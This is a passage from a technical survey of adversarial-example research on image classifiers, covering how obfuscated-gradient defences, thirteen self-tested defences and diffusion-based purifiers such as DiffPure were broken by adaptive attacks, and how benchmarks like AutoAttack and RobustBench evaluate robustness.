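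Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA with the identity function against rounding and JPEG compression. Against total variation minimisation and quilting, they combined BPDA with averaging over the random choices. The strongest transformations had kept over 60% accuracy when the change was 1% as long as the picture, taking a picture's length as its straight-line distance from black. The new attack reduced this accuracy to 0% with changes of the same length, and every picture received the wrong label the attacker had chosen. For a picture of medium brightness, a change of this length is little more than one level per pixel value, and it is a sixth as long as the changes in the 31–48% tests.

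### Averaging over the defence's random choices

The remedy for a stochastic gradient is *expectation over transformation*. Let t be a random transformation and f the network. The attacker wants a picture that fools the network on average over t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ].

At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves in the average direction. Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then has the wrong sign 37% of the time, and the average of ten draws only 15%. The attacker needs to know only the distribution of the defence's random choices and does not have to predict them.

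Cihang Xie and colleagues had proposed the resizing defence for a network that takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. The defence enlarges each picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Their strongest attack optimised each picture against a small fixed selection of these patterns, and the network still correctly labelled 32.8% of the pictures it had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible".

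The small selection had let the attack overfit, finding changes that worked for those patterns but failed for others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner instead drew new patterns at each step, which avoids going through the whole list, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the defended network was wrong ten times out of ten.

Stochastic activation pruning failed in the same way. It switches off units at random, with probabilities that depend on how active each unit is. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that take one step along one random gradient. The new attack used ten draws per step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero that had made the gradients explode. It reduced accuracy to 9% at half the usual budget and 0% at the full budget. A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner had defeated the dropout detector in nearly the same way, by sampling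 many versions of the network.

### Searching where the long computation changes nothing

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both assume that attacked pictures lie off the surface of natural ones, an idea Feinman and colleagues had used for detection. They try to move each picture back onto the surface before classifying it, as purifiers built on diffusion models later did. PixelDefend searches for a more probable picture within a small distance of the input. Its designers reported 46% accuracy at the usual perturbation limit. They thought attacking the whole system was impractical because differentiating through the search took a lot of computation and made gradients vanish. BPDA avoids this by treating the entire search as the identity function when computing gradients, and it reduced accuracy to 9%.

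Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture resembling the training data. To classify a picture x, it runs many steps of gradient descent to find the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z). Differentiating through all those steps fails, so the attackers tried *reparameterisation*, which removes the steps from the formula.

1. Let g be the long computation that maps a picture onto the surface. Choose a differentiable function h whose outputs already lie on the surface, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself.
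2. Search over z instead of over pixels, with x′ = h(z) as the attacked picture.
3. The defended system then computes f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)). The attacker only has to differentiate through f and h, once each.

For handwritten digits, the search minimised the distance between G(z) and the original picture plus a term that rewards a wrong label. It succeeded every time, with changes about 1.46 times as large as those needed against an undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce pictures that look like one digit but are classified as another, so attacked pictures need not lie off the surface.

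These pictures would defeat a version of Defense-GAN that always found the closest z, but they did not defeat the real one, because its gradient descent is imperfect and shifts even a picture already on the surface. BPDA succeeded against the real version 45% of the time, which leaves the 55% accuracy in the table. Part of that accuracy comes from errors in the defence's search, and a better attack could lower it.

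### Warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five symptoms of a masked gradient. In each case, an attack that should be stronger does no better than a weaker one, or an attack fails when it should be certain to succeed.

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps, probably because the longer search is getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker could run any black-box attack.
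- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not always succeed. It should, since it could replace the picture with one from another class.
- Random sampling within the budget, for example 100,000 tries, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Several of the original papers already contained such evidence. Adversarial examples made on another network reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. An unlimited attack on Defense-GAN fooled the most vulnerable version only 30% of the time. The paper on the neighbour-distance detector reported an unlimited attack that never succeeded. That attack's gradient followed the picture's current nearest neighbours, which switch abruptly as the picture changes. Carlini and Wagner's older attack,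 aimed only at the classifier and set to produce very confident wrong labels, got past the detector, which accepted 97% of the attacked pictures and 98% of clean ones.

The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Random sampling seldom finds errors even in undefended networks when the noise is small, so finding none does little to rule out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test for masking, and object that the signs do not cover every case. The original study claimed only that every masking defence its authors knew of showed at least one sign.

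Researchers can also miss clear signs of a problem. In May 2024, Carlini described a defence whose accuracy fell to 0% after a change to one line of code. The paper had been accepted at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, even though its own figures showed that the evaluation was faulty.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also say that evaluations using several attacks should take the best attack for each picture before averaging across pictures, since a real attacker can try them all.

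### Disputes over the threat model

Some designers replied that they had only claimed security against attackers who do not know about the defence. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, responded to this argument from a paper on a denoising network, which used "white-box" for attackers who knew the classifier but not the denoiser. They answered that a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and that many earlier schemes already resisted attackers who did not consider this. Even a black-box attacker may know the type of defence and lack only its parameters. The denoiser was differentiable, so ordinary PGD through the whole system reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255. BPDA did the same to a defence that randomly replaces pixels with nearby ones.

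The threat models in the nine ICLR papers allowed for a white-box attacker, and the attacks stayed within them. The attackers knew the distribution of the random choices but not the choices themselves, a limit that favours the defender.

A defender who relies on secrecy has a better argument when the secret is specific. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that Guo and colleagues' quilting defence may be stronger if the attacker does not know the exact quilting process. They allow a defender to keep some things secret, including the network's parameters, but think a convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can send queries.

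"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" rejects limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a maximum of a few thousand steps. It argues that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness. The search against Defense-GAN took 50,000 steps per picture but ran in less than a minute. The argument is sound for such small differences in time, though a defence that made attacks require a billion times as much computation would be useful even if adversarial examples remained.

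Another objection was that the attacks broke the parts of some defences separately but never tested them together. In a talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, its authors conceded this, but said that a combination of weak defences is usually weak too unless there is reason to think the parts cover each other's weaknesses. They also had not usually tested the defences with adversarial training added. Where they had, the results did not support the objection, since PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained network and thermometer encoding made one easier to attack.

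## Thirteen defences their authors had already attacked (2020)

After these failures, designers began to attack their own defences before publishing them. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, and bypassed every one. The designers of twelve of them replied and confirmed the results.

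Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all thirteen papers included an adaptive test, but they describe three as having none and a fourth as having no explicit one. The other nine are more interesting because their designers had tried to think like an attacker.

### Choosing the thirteen

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that had passed review at one of the three conferences and clearly illustrated some idea. When two defences shared an idea, or seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. They reported on every defence they selected, so they did not leave out any that survived.

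The failure of all thirteen defences does not show how often published defences fail, because the sample was not random. If nine in ten new papers refined adversarial training and held up, while the tenth tried something new and failed, a selection of one defence per idea could consist almost entirely of failures. The result is better evidence about testing, because competent designers attacked their own work and reviewers accepted the tests, yet the reported robustness figures were still too high.

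### k-Winners-Take-All: a network full of jumps

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, made a network discontinuous on purpose. Most networks pass each layer's outputs through a continuous function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Xiao and colleagues instead kept the k largest outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero.

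Suppose a layer outputs 0.9, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.1, and k is 2, so only the two largest outputs are kept. The next layer multiplies the four positions by 1, 4, −3 and 2 and adds the results, giving 0.9 + 2.04 = 2.94. If a tiny change to the picture lowers the second output to 0.49, the third output takes its place and the total drops to 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6.

Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a layer with random weights, the input change needed to replace one of the surviving outputs shrinks as the layer gets wider. In a wide network, almost any small step away from a picture crosses a jump in the network's function. Training still works because it changes the parameters instead of the picture, and those changes rarely cross a jump. They knew that BPDA had broken earlier defences with shattered gradients, but they knew of no smooth approximation to their function and argued that the errors of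 any approximation would build up from layer to layer.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, at about the usual budget of 8/255, with four white-box attacks and one transfer attack, which used adversarial images made against another network. The table compares their results for networks that keep a tenth of each layer's outputs with the accuracy Tramèr and colleagues later measured.

| Network | Clean | Worst of the designers' attacks | New attack |
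|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then moved a picture gradually in a random direction and plotted the correct label's lead over the next-highest label. Within a 0.1% change to the picture, the lead jumped repeatedly to new levels and stayed roughly constant between jumps.

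The gradient at a single point misses these jumps, so the attacker needs the trend over many of them. Let L be the loss, and let S(x) be the average of L(x + δ) over random Gaussian changes δ with standard deviation σ. S is smooth even where L jumps, because a small step only slightly alters the share of noisy copies on each side of a jump. Its gradient is

∇S(x) = average of δ · ( L(x + δ) − L(x − δ) ) / (2σ²).

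The formula uses only values of L, so it works whether or not L has a gradient. Suppose the loss jumps by 1 every 0.01 along some direction and is flat in between. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but from 0.03 behind the picture to 0.03 ahead of it the loss rises by 6, an average slope of 100.

The new attack used 20,000 random changes with σ = 8/255 at each of 100 steps, or about two million runs of the network per picture. The main text describes finite differences, but the appendix formula averages gradients at the noisy points, which would leave out the jumps. Xiao and colleagues were right that the jumps are dense and stop ordinary PGD, but the new attack succeeds because a larger slope remains underneath them.

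The jumps also made adversarial training ineffective, although it gives a ReLU network about 44% accuracy under the designers' attacks. PGD probably found few real adversarial examples during training, so the network did not learn to resist them, as had happened with thermometer encoding.

A standard check for gradient masking had given false reassurance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists black-box attacks that beat white-box ones as a sign of masking, which Xiao and colleagues looked for and did not find. But their only black-box attacks used pictures made to fool another network. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of these transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom refute a claim of 50% accuracy. An attack that queried the network directly would have been a better check.

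### The Odds Are Odd: how scores shift under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used noise to detect attacked pictures. They found that adding noise to an attacked picture tends to shift the network's scores back towards the correct class, while a natural picture's scores shift in no particular direction. They ruled out the explanation that attacked pictures lie closer to the boundary. In one CIFAR-10 network, attacked pictures were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, compared with 0.27 for natural ones.

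Let y be the label the network gives to picture x, and let z_y and z_i be the scores of y and another label i. The detector computes

D_i(x) = [ z_y(x) − z_i(x) ] − average over noise of [ z_y(x + δ) − z_i(x + δ) ].

D_i is the lead of y over i in the original picture minus its average lead in noisy copies. The detector rejects the picture if D_i is above a threshold for any i. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.1% of pictures from a standard PGD attack and wrongly rejected 0.2% of natural ones.

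Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies, following the method Carlini and Wagner had used against dropout. The detector still caught 71.4% of the attacked pictures, with 4.5% false alarms.

Tramèr and colleagues examined the two parts of D_i separately: the label's lead without noise and its lead under noise. Suppose a natural picture has a lead of 10, which falls to 9 under noise, so D_i is 1. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just across the boundary, where the wrong label might lead by 0.5 without noise and trail by 6 with it, so D_i is 6.5. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it might produce a lead of 40 that falls to 25 under noise, giving a D_i of 15. Averaging PGD over noise raises the lead under noise, but the lead without noise can grow too. The designers'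 attack therefore produced pictures that were classified with suspiciously high confidence.

An attacker needs a wrong label with an ordinary lead and ordinary stability. Tramèr and colleagues chose a natural picture x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

|z(x′) − z(x_t)|²,

the squared distance between the two lists of scores. At a budget of 8/255 this always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures. A much slower version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When they averaged the new loss over noisy copies, the detector caught none, so it was more likely to reject a natural picture than an attacked one. Hossein Hosseini and colleagues had independently published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

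Both the designers' attack and the final one averaged over noise, and the difference between 71.4% and zero comes from the choice of loss. The new loss may work less well on an adversarially trained network, because earlier work found it hard to match the scores of a picture from another class on such networks. Tramèr and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Turning a Weakness into a Strength: stable in noise, close to the boundary

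The random-noise studies found that natural pictures usually keep their label in moderate noise even though a short, well-chosen step would change it. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, subtitled *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, treated this combination as the mark of an unaltered picture. Their detector applies two tests:

- It adds Gaussian noise and rejects the picture if the class probabilities change too much.
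- It runs a gradient attack on the picture and rejects it if the label takes too many steps to change. It does this once for a chosen wrong label and once for any other label.

An attacked picture just across the boundary should fail the noise test. If the attacker pushes it deeper into the wrong class to make it stable, it should fail the step test. When Yu and colleagues optimised pictures against the noise test alone, the pictures moved away from the boundary at about the point where they began to pass the test.

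For their own adaptive test, the designers combined four terms in one loss: one for a wrong label, one for stability in noise, and one for each of the two versions of the step test. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, or about 25 levels, which is often visible. In the worst case on ImageNet, the detector caught 49% of attacked pictures when it rejected 20% of natural photographs, and 26.4% when it rejected 10%. An earlier detector caught almost none. On CIFAR-10 the worst results were 37.4% and 18.7%. The designers acknowledged that both of their assumptions fail there, because the CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise and they expected its pictures to lie farther from the boundary.

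Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy four terms at once. PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss, but over 32% of the time with a loss based on the gap between scores. The two normally differ by a few points at most, so they checked the code and found that it used the gradient itself instead of its sign. When a network is confident, the gradient of the usual loss can be as small as 0.00001, so these steps barely change the picture. The detector counted its steps with the same code, so a high count could reflect a small gradient instead of a long distance to the boundary.

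Their attack drops the combined loss:

1. Run PGD, with the sign, for 100 steps to turn the original x into a picture x′ that the network mislabels with high confidence. It is stable in noise but too far from the boundary.
2. Form the blend αx′ + (1 − α)x, starting with α = ½. Every blend stays within the budget because it lies between the two pictures.
3. If the blend passes the noise test and fails the step test, it is too deep in the wrong class, so lower α. If it fails the noise test and passes the step test, it is too close to the boundary, so raise α. Halve the remaining range each time.
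4. Stop when a blend passes both tests. If one fails both, start again from a new x′.

(The two adjustments in step 3 are swapped in the appendix.) The attack stayed within the designers' own threat model. It reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images.

Yu and colleagues saw the loss terms for the two tests conflict during their search and concluded that no attacked picture could pass both. Their search showed only that gradient descent on this particular loss could not satisfy both tests. Because natural photographs vary a lot and the thresholds have to accept most of them, a range of positions in the wrong class also passes both tests.

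### What the designers' attacks missed

The table lists other defences from the study that have CIFAR-10 accuracies before and after the new attack. The budget for the disagreeing networks is 0.01, about a third of the usual one.

| Defence | Before | After | Main gap in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new training loss | 24% | under 0.5% | attacked through a different loss |
| Error-correcting codes across many networks | 57% | under 5% | an unstable calculation hid the gradient |
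| Several networks trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | stopped after ten short steps |
| Averaging over blends with other pictures | 57% | 43.9% | did not attack the averaging itself |
| A classifier with one detector per class | 30% | 11% | could target the wrong detector |
| The same detectors without the classifier | 55% | 37% | the loss could rise without changing the label |

One lesson is to attack the whole defence, including its random choices. The defence that averages over blends mixes each input with randomly chosen pictures. Its designers tested it by averaging the results of several attacks that ignored the blending. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the blending, and accuracy fell to about that of the underlying adversarially trained network, 42.5%. Another defence, ME-Net, discards random pixels and rebuilds the picture. Its designers used BPDA for the rebuilding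 but did not average over the discarded pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues did both, accuracy fell to 15%. Even without the rebuilding step, no attack got the network below 10%, so training on rebuilt pictures seems to have given it some real resistance.

The loss also has to match the attacker's goal. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the defence with one detector per class to hold, because it was simple and its designers seemed to have done everything right. An attack on it succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong label and the detector for that label accepts the picture. The designers' loss rewarded a high score from any wrong detector, even one the defence would not use, so a perfect search could still return a picture that failed to fool the defence. The new attack took each wrong label in turn and targeted the classifier, then that label's detector.

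Complicated defences can have simple weak points. One of the thirteen combined three networks, random sampling, a four-part score for each label and a rejection step. Only one of the four parts differed much between labels, and attacking that part alone with PGD cut the classifier's accuracy below 5%. While trying random noise, Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that the handwritten-digit version mislabelled unaltered pictures 5–10% of the time because its random samples varied. An attacker could submit the same digit repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it.

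No single attack would have worked on all thirteen. Running standard attacks properly was enough against the networks trained to disagree. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, using 250 steps cut it to 10%, making three attempts per picture cut it to 7%, and switching to a different standard attack cut it to zero. Searching longer would not have helped against *The Odds are Odd*, because a longer search for high loss produces even more suspicious pictures. Tramèr and colleagues used only existing techniques, and they ask others not to use these attacks as templates, since for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

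### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The results of adaptive attacks are hard to compare because they depend on the skill of whoever designs the attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a test with no settings to adjust. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best picture so far.

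The trouble with the usual loss is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no label, but it pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein replaced this loss with a ratio:

−( correct score − highest other score ) / ( highest score − third-highest score ).

For scores of 10, 8 and 5, with the correct label scoring highest, the ratio is −2/5 = −0.4, and multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.7% accuracy when Auto-PGD used the usual loss, but only 41.2% when it used a version of the ratio aimed at particular wrong labels.

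AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss
- Auto-PGD with the ratio, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the scores but no gradient

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13. One network fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. AutoAttack also reduced the accuracy of ME-Net combined with adversarial training from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

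Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) based the public leaderboard in *RobustBench* on AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The leaderboard excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that run an optimisation loop for each picture. These are close to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient found in 2018. Excluding these networks makes the rankings more trustworthy because a fixed test is least reliable for such defences.

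AutoAttack can overestimate the accuracy of a network that follows all three rules. A k-Winners-Take-All network with a reported accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.5% under AutoAttack. Run separately, the better version of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 32.3%, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack, which uses no gradient, reduced accuracy to 20.4%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. The attack that averages over nearby points had already reduced a similar network's accuracy to 0.16%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The leaderboard also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

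Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. They ran it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and it only partly broke two that the tailored attacks broke completely. It cannot be applied directly to detectors such as *The Odds are Odd*, because its attacks are designed to change the label and ignore rejection. Because the test is fixed and public, a designer can also keep adjusting a defence until it passes, and the score then measures resistance to AutoAttack's four attacks.

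## Diffusion models that clean the image before it is classified (2022–2026)

AutoAttack is least reliable against defences that make random choices and run a long computation on each picture, as purifiers built on diffusion models do. Like PixelDefend and Defense-GAN before them, these purifiers try to make an attacked picture look natural again before it reaches the classifier, but they use much better models of natural images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, reported that their purifier, DiffPure, beat the best adversarially trained networks. Stronger attacks have since removed most of that lead, though some robustness remains.

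### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the noise in a noisy picture. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure instead starts from the input picture x and adds only a moderate amount of noise.

1. DiffPure computes √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where z holds independent draws from the standard bell curve. A smaller α means more noise.
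2. The diffusion model removes the noise in about 100 small steps. Each step subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack but weak enough to preserve the object. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones, and they infer that the noise washes out the attack. At their CIFAR-10 setting, noise alone can't do this. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 and the noise changes a typical pixel value by about 43 levels on the 256-level scale, while the attacker may change it by at most 8. But only noise along the attack's direction can hide the attack. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8 levels moves the picture 443 levels in one direction, where the noise is only about 43.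 The denoising steps therefore have to remove most of the attack.

A second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified picture and the clean original. This bound is never smaller than the distance between the attacked picture and the original, so the theorem does not show that purification brings a picture closer to the original.

DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 70.6%, 5.4 points higher than the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data. DiffPure needs no training on attacks, so it is not tied to one threat model. One network trained against limited changes to each pixel value had 49.0% accuracy under such attacks, but 19.2% when the limit was on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and 4.8% under small spatial distortions. DiffPure's reported accuracy in the same three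 tests was 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%.

### Why the gradient was hard to compute

An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to backpropagate through every denoising step, and each step runs a large network. Backpropagation normally keeps the intermediate results of all the steps in memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of memory. The fresh noise is another obstacle, and *DiffAttack* (2023) also identifies vanishing or exploding gradients.

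Many designers of earlier purifiers had settled for BPDA, with the identity function standing in for the purifier. Nie and colleagues went further and used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation backward from the purifier's output to its input, so the attacker does not have to store the steps in between. They also averaged the gradient over 20 random runs. But the adjoint gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver that computes it.

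When Nie and colleagues made the denoising steps deterministic, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, though the randomness could also have been weakening their attack.

### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Lee and Kim avoided the memory problem by backpropagating through a copy of the purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tried the resulting images on the full defence. Combined with PGD and averaging over random runs, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when the attack used adjoint gradients.

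The choice of attack also affected the result. The defence kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, even with the better gradients, and 81.5% under BPDA. Its measured robust accuracy therefore ranged from 47% to 81%.

BPDA also failed to reveal large differences between designs. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, steers each denoising step towards the input so that the picture keeps its content. Under BPDA, accuracy was between 74% and 76% with or without steering. Under the stronger attack, it was 38.4% without steering, 24.1% with GDMP's usual steering, and 6.9% with steering based on structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. The structural similarity version had the highest clean accuracy of the three, 93.8%. Steering towards an attacked picture probably restores some of the attack along with the content.

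Lee and Kim found that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers less robust, contrary to what Nie and colleagues had reported. Under attack, one such classifier had 69.0% accuracy on its own, 58.2% behind a purifier with moderate noise and 53.0% behind one with more noise.

Two later evaluations computed the gradient through the whole defence. *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.8% for DiffPure with a larger classifier. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) used checkpointing, which saves only the image and the random noise at each step. The attacker then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time, computing its derivative and multiplying it into the gradient. This takes about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

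The table compares results for DiffPure on the same dataset, budget and classifier. Budgets written as fractions limit the change to each pixel value, and the budget of 0.5 limits the straight-line distance from the original image. The figures from Du and colleagues are for PGD, first with one purification run per image and then with the classifier's scores averaged over 50 runs.

| Dataset, budget and classifier | Nie and colleagues | Lee and Kim | *ADBM* | Du and colleagues, 1 run | Du and colleagues, 50 runs |
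|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.6% | 46.8% | – | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.3% | 51.1% | 45.8% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 78.6% | 79.5% | – | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255, ResNet-50 | 40.9% | 38.7% | – | 24% | 22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255, WideResNet-50-2 | 44.4% | – | – | 33% | 34% |

The CIFAR-10 tests used about 510 images, so their margin of error is roughly plus or minus four points. The fall from 70.6% is far larger than that, but the difference between 46.8% and 41.8% could be partly due to chance. The last two ImageNet columns are based on only 100 images, so their margin is about eight or nine points. Du and colleagues ran 50 attack steps on ImageNet, while Lee and Kim ran only 20, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

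DiffPure's original claim held up much better for the distance budget of 0.5, which is less than a third of the distance an attacker can cover by changing every value by 8/255. Even at 8/255, an accuracy above 40% is a real improvement on an ordinary classifier, whose accuracy typically falls to zero, but it is well below the 66.0% that Lee and Kim measured for an adversarially trained network of the same size.

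Exact gradients did more damage to an older purifier that cleans pictures with 1,500 small random steps. An energy-based model, a network that gives natural pictures a low score, guides these steps. Mitch Hill helped design that defence and is also an author of the new attack. In a version with a smoother network, accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under exact gradients.

### What counts as success against a random defence

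DiffPure draws new noise each time it cleans an image, so the same picture can get different labels on different runs. Suppose an altered picture gets a wrong label in 10% of runs. A test with one run will usually count the picture as robust. If the defence averages its scores over 50 runs, it will almost certainly choose the correct label. Without averaging, an attacker who can submit the picture 20 times and needs only one wrong label has an 88% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.9²⁰).

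The right rule depends on how many attempts the system allows. A test that allows many attempts also needs a comparison with clean pictures, because the purifier adds benign instability. If DiffPure mislabels a clean picture in 2% of runs, there is a 64% chance of at least one wrong label in 50 runs, even without an attack. A test without this comparison could attribute those errors to the attacker.

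Du and colleagues found this kind of problem in *DiffAttack*'s evaluation, which counted an attack as successful the first time a random run gave a wrong label. *DiffAttack* had reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues ran the same attack, saved the final images and averaged over 50 new runs, accuracy was 61.6%. They define the defended classifier as the average over all possible runs, which makes results repeatable but also changes the defence slightly, since averaging raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3%.

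Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, argue that the usual tests still make DiffPure-style purifiers look more robust than they are. They gave the attacker the exact noise the defence would use. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% with unknown noise to 23.7% with known noise. On ImageNet, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. The ImageNet test used only BPDA, so a better attack might lower both ImageNet figures. Liu and Wei also cite another group that fixed the noise in the same way and measured 16.8%.

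They attribute this to averaging over random runs, which finds a direction that works moderately well against many versions of the defence, although only one version processes the picture. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 is a perfect match, the averaged direction scored only 0.17 against the best direction for the actual noise, compared with 0.08 for an attack built against a single different draw of noise. They therefore regard much of the robustness reported for these purifiers as gradient masking.

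This conclusion goes too far if the attacker can't know the noise. Suppose a defence chooses at random between two networks, and one change to a picture fools only the first while another fools only the second. An attacker who knows the choice always succeeds, but one who doesn't can succeed only half the time, even with a perfect search. A better gradient can't remove this protection, because it comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the choice. The 23.7% figure therefore applies to a system whose noise is predictable, for example because it reuses a random seed. For fresh noise, the full-gradient results are more relevant. The drop from 71.9% also exaggerates the effect of knowing the noise, because averaging alone reduced accuracy to 59.3% in the same experiments.

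Designers can also add randomness. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, varied the share of fresh noise in each denoising step from zero to one. Accuracy under PGD with gradients averaged over repeated runs rose steadily with that share, and they describe robustness as almost proportional to randomness. But more randomness also makes the averaged gradient less accurate, which can weaken the attack. A tester could separate this effect from real protection by averaging over more runs until accuracy stops falling.

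### What purification does to a picture

Liu and Wei found that purification moves an attacked picture further from the clean original, which contradicts the natural explanation that the remaining robustness comes from bringing the picture closer to it. On CIFAR-10, the attacked pictures were on average 1.08 from the originals in straight-line distance, and the purified ones were 3.64 away. The purified pictures also looked less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. Most of the movement came from the purifier's own noise, which affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did.

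If the noise is the same each time, however, purification brings nearby inputs closer together. Liu and Wei measure this with a compression rate. For a purifier f with fixed noise and a small random change η to a picture x, the rate is

|f(x + η) − f(x)| / |η|.

At a rate of 0.23, a random change of length 1 reaches the classifier with length 0.23. The classifier therefore receives images from a smaller neighbourhood around the picture, which is less likely to cross a decision boundary. In their CIFAR-10 tests with known noise, accuracy under PGD rose as the rate fell.

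| Noise steps | Compression rate | Accuracy under PGD, noise known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

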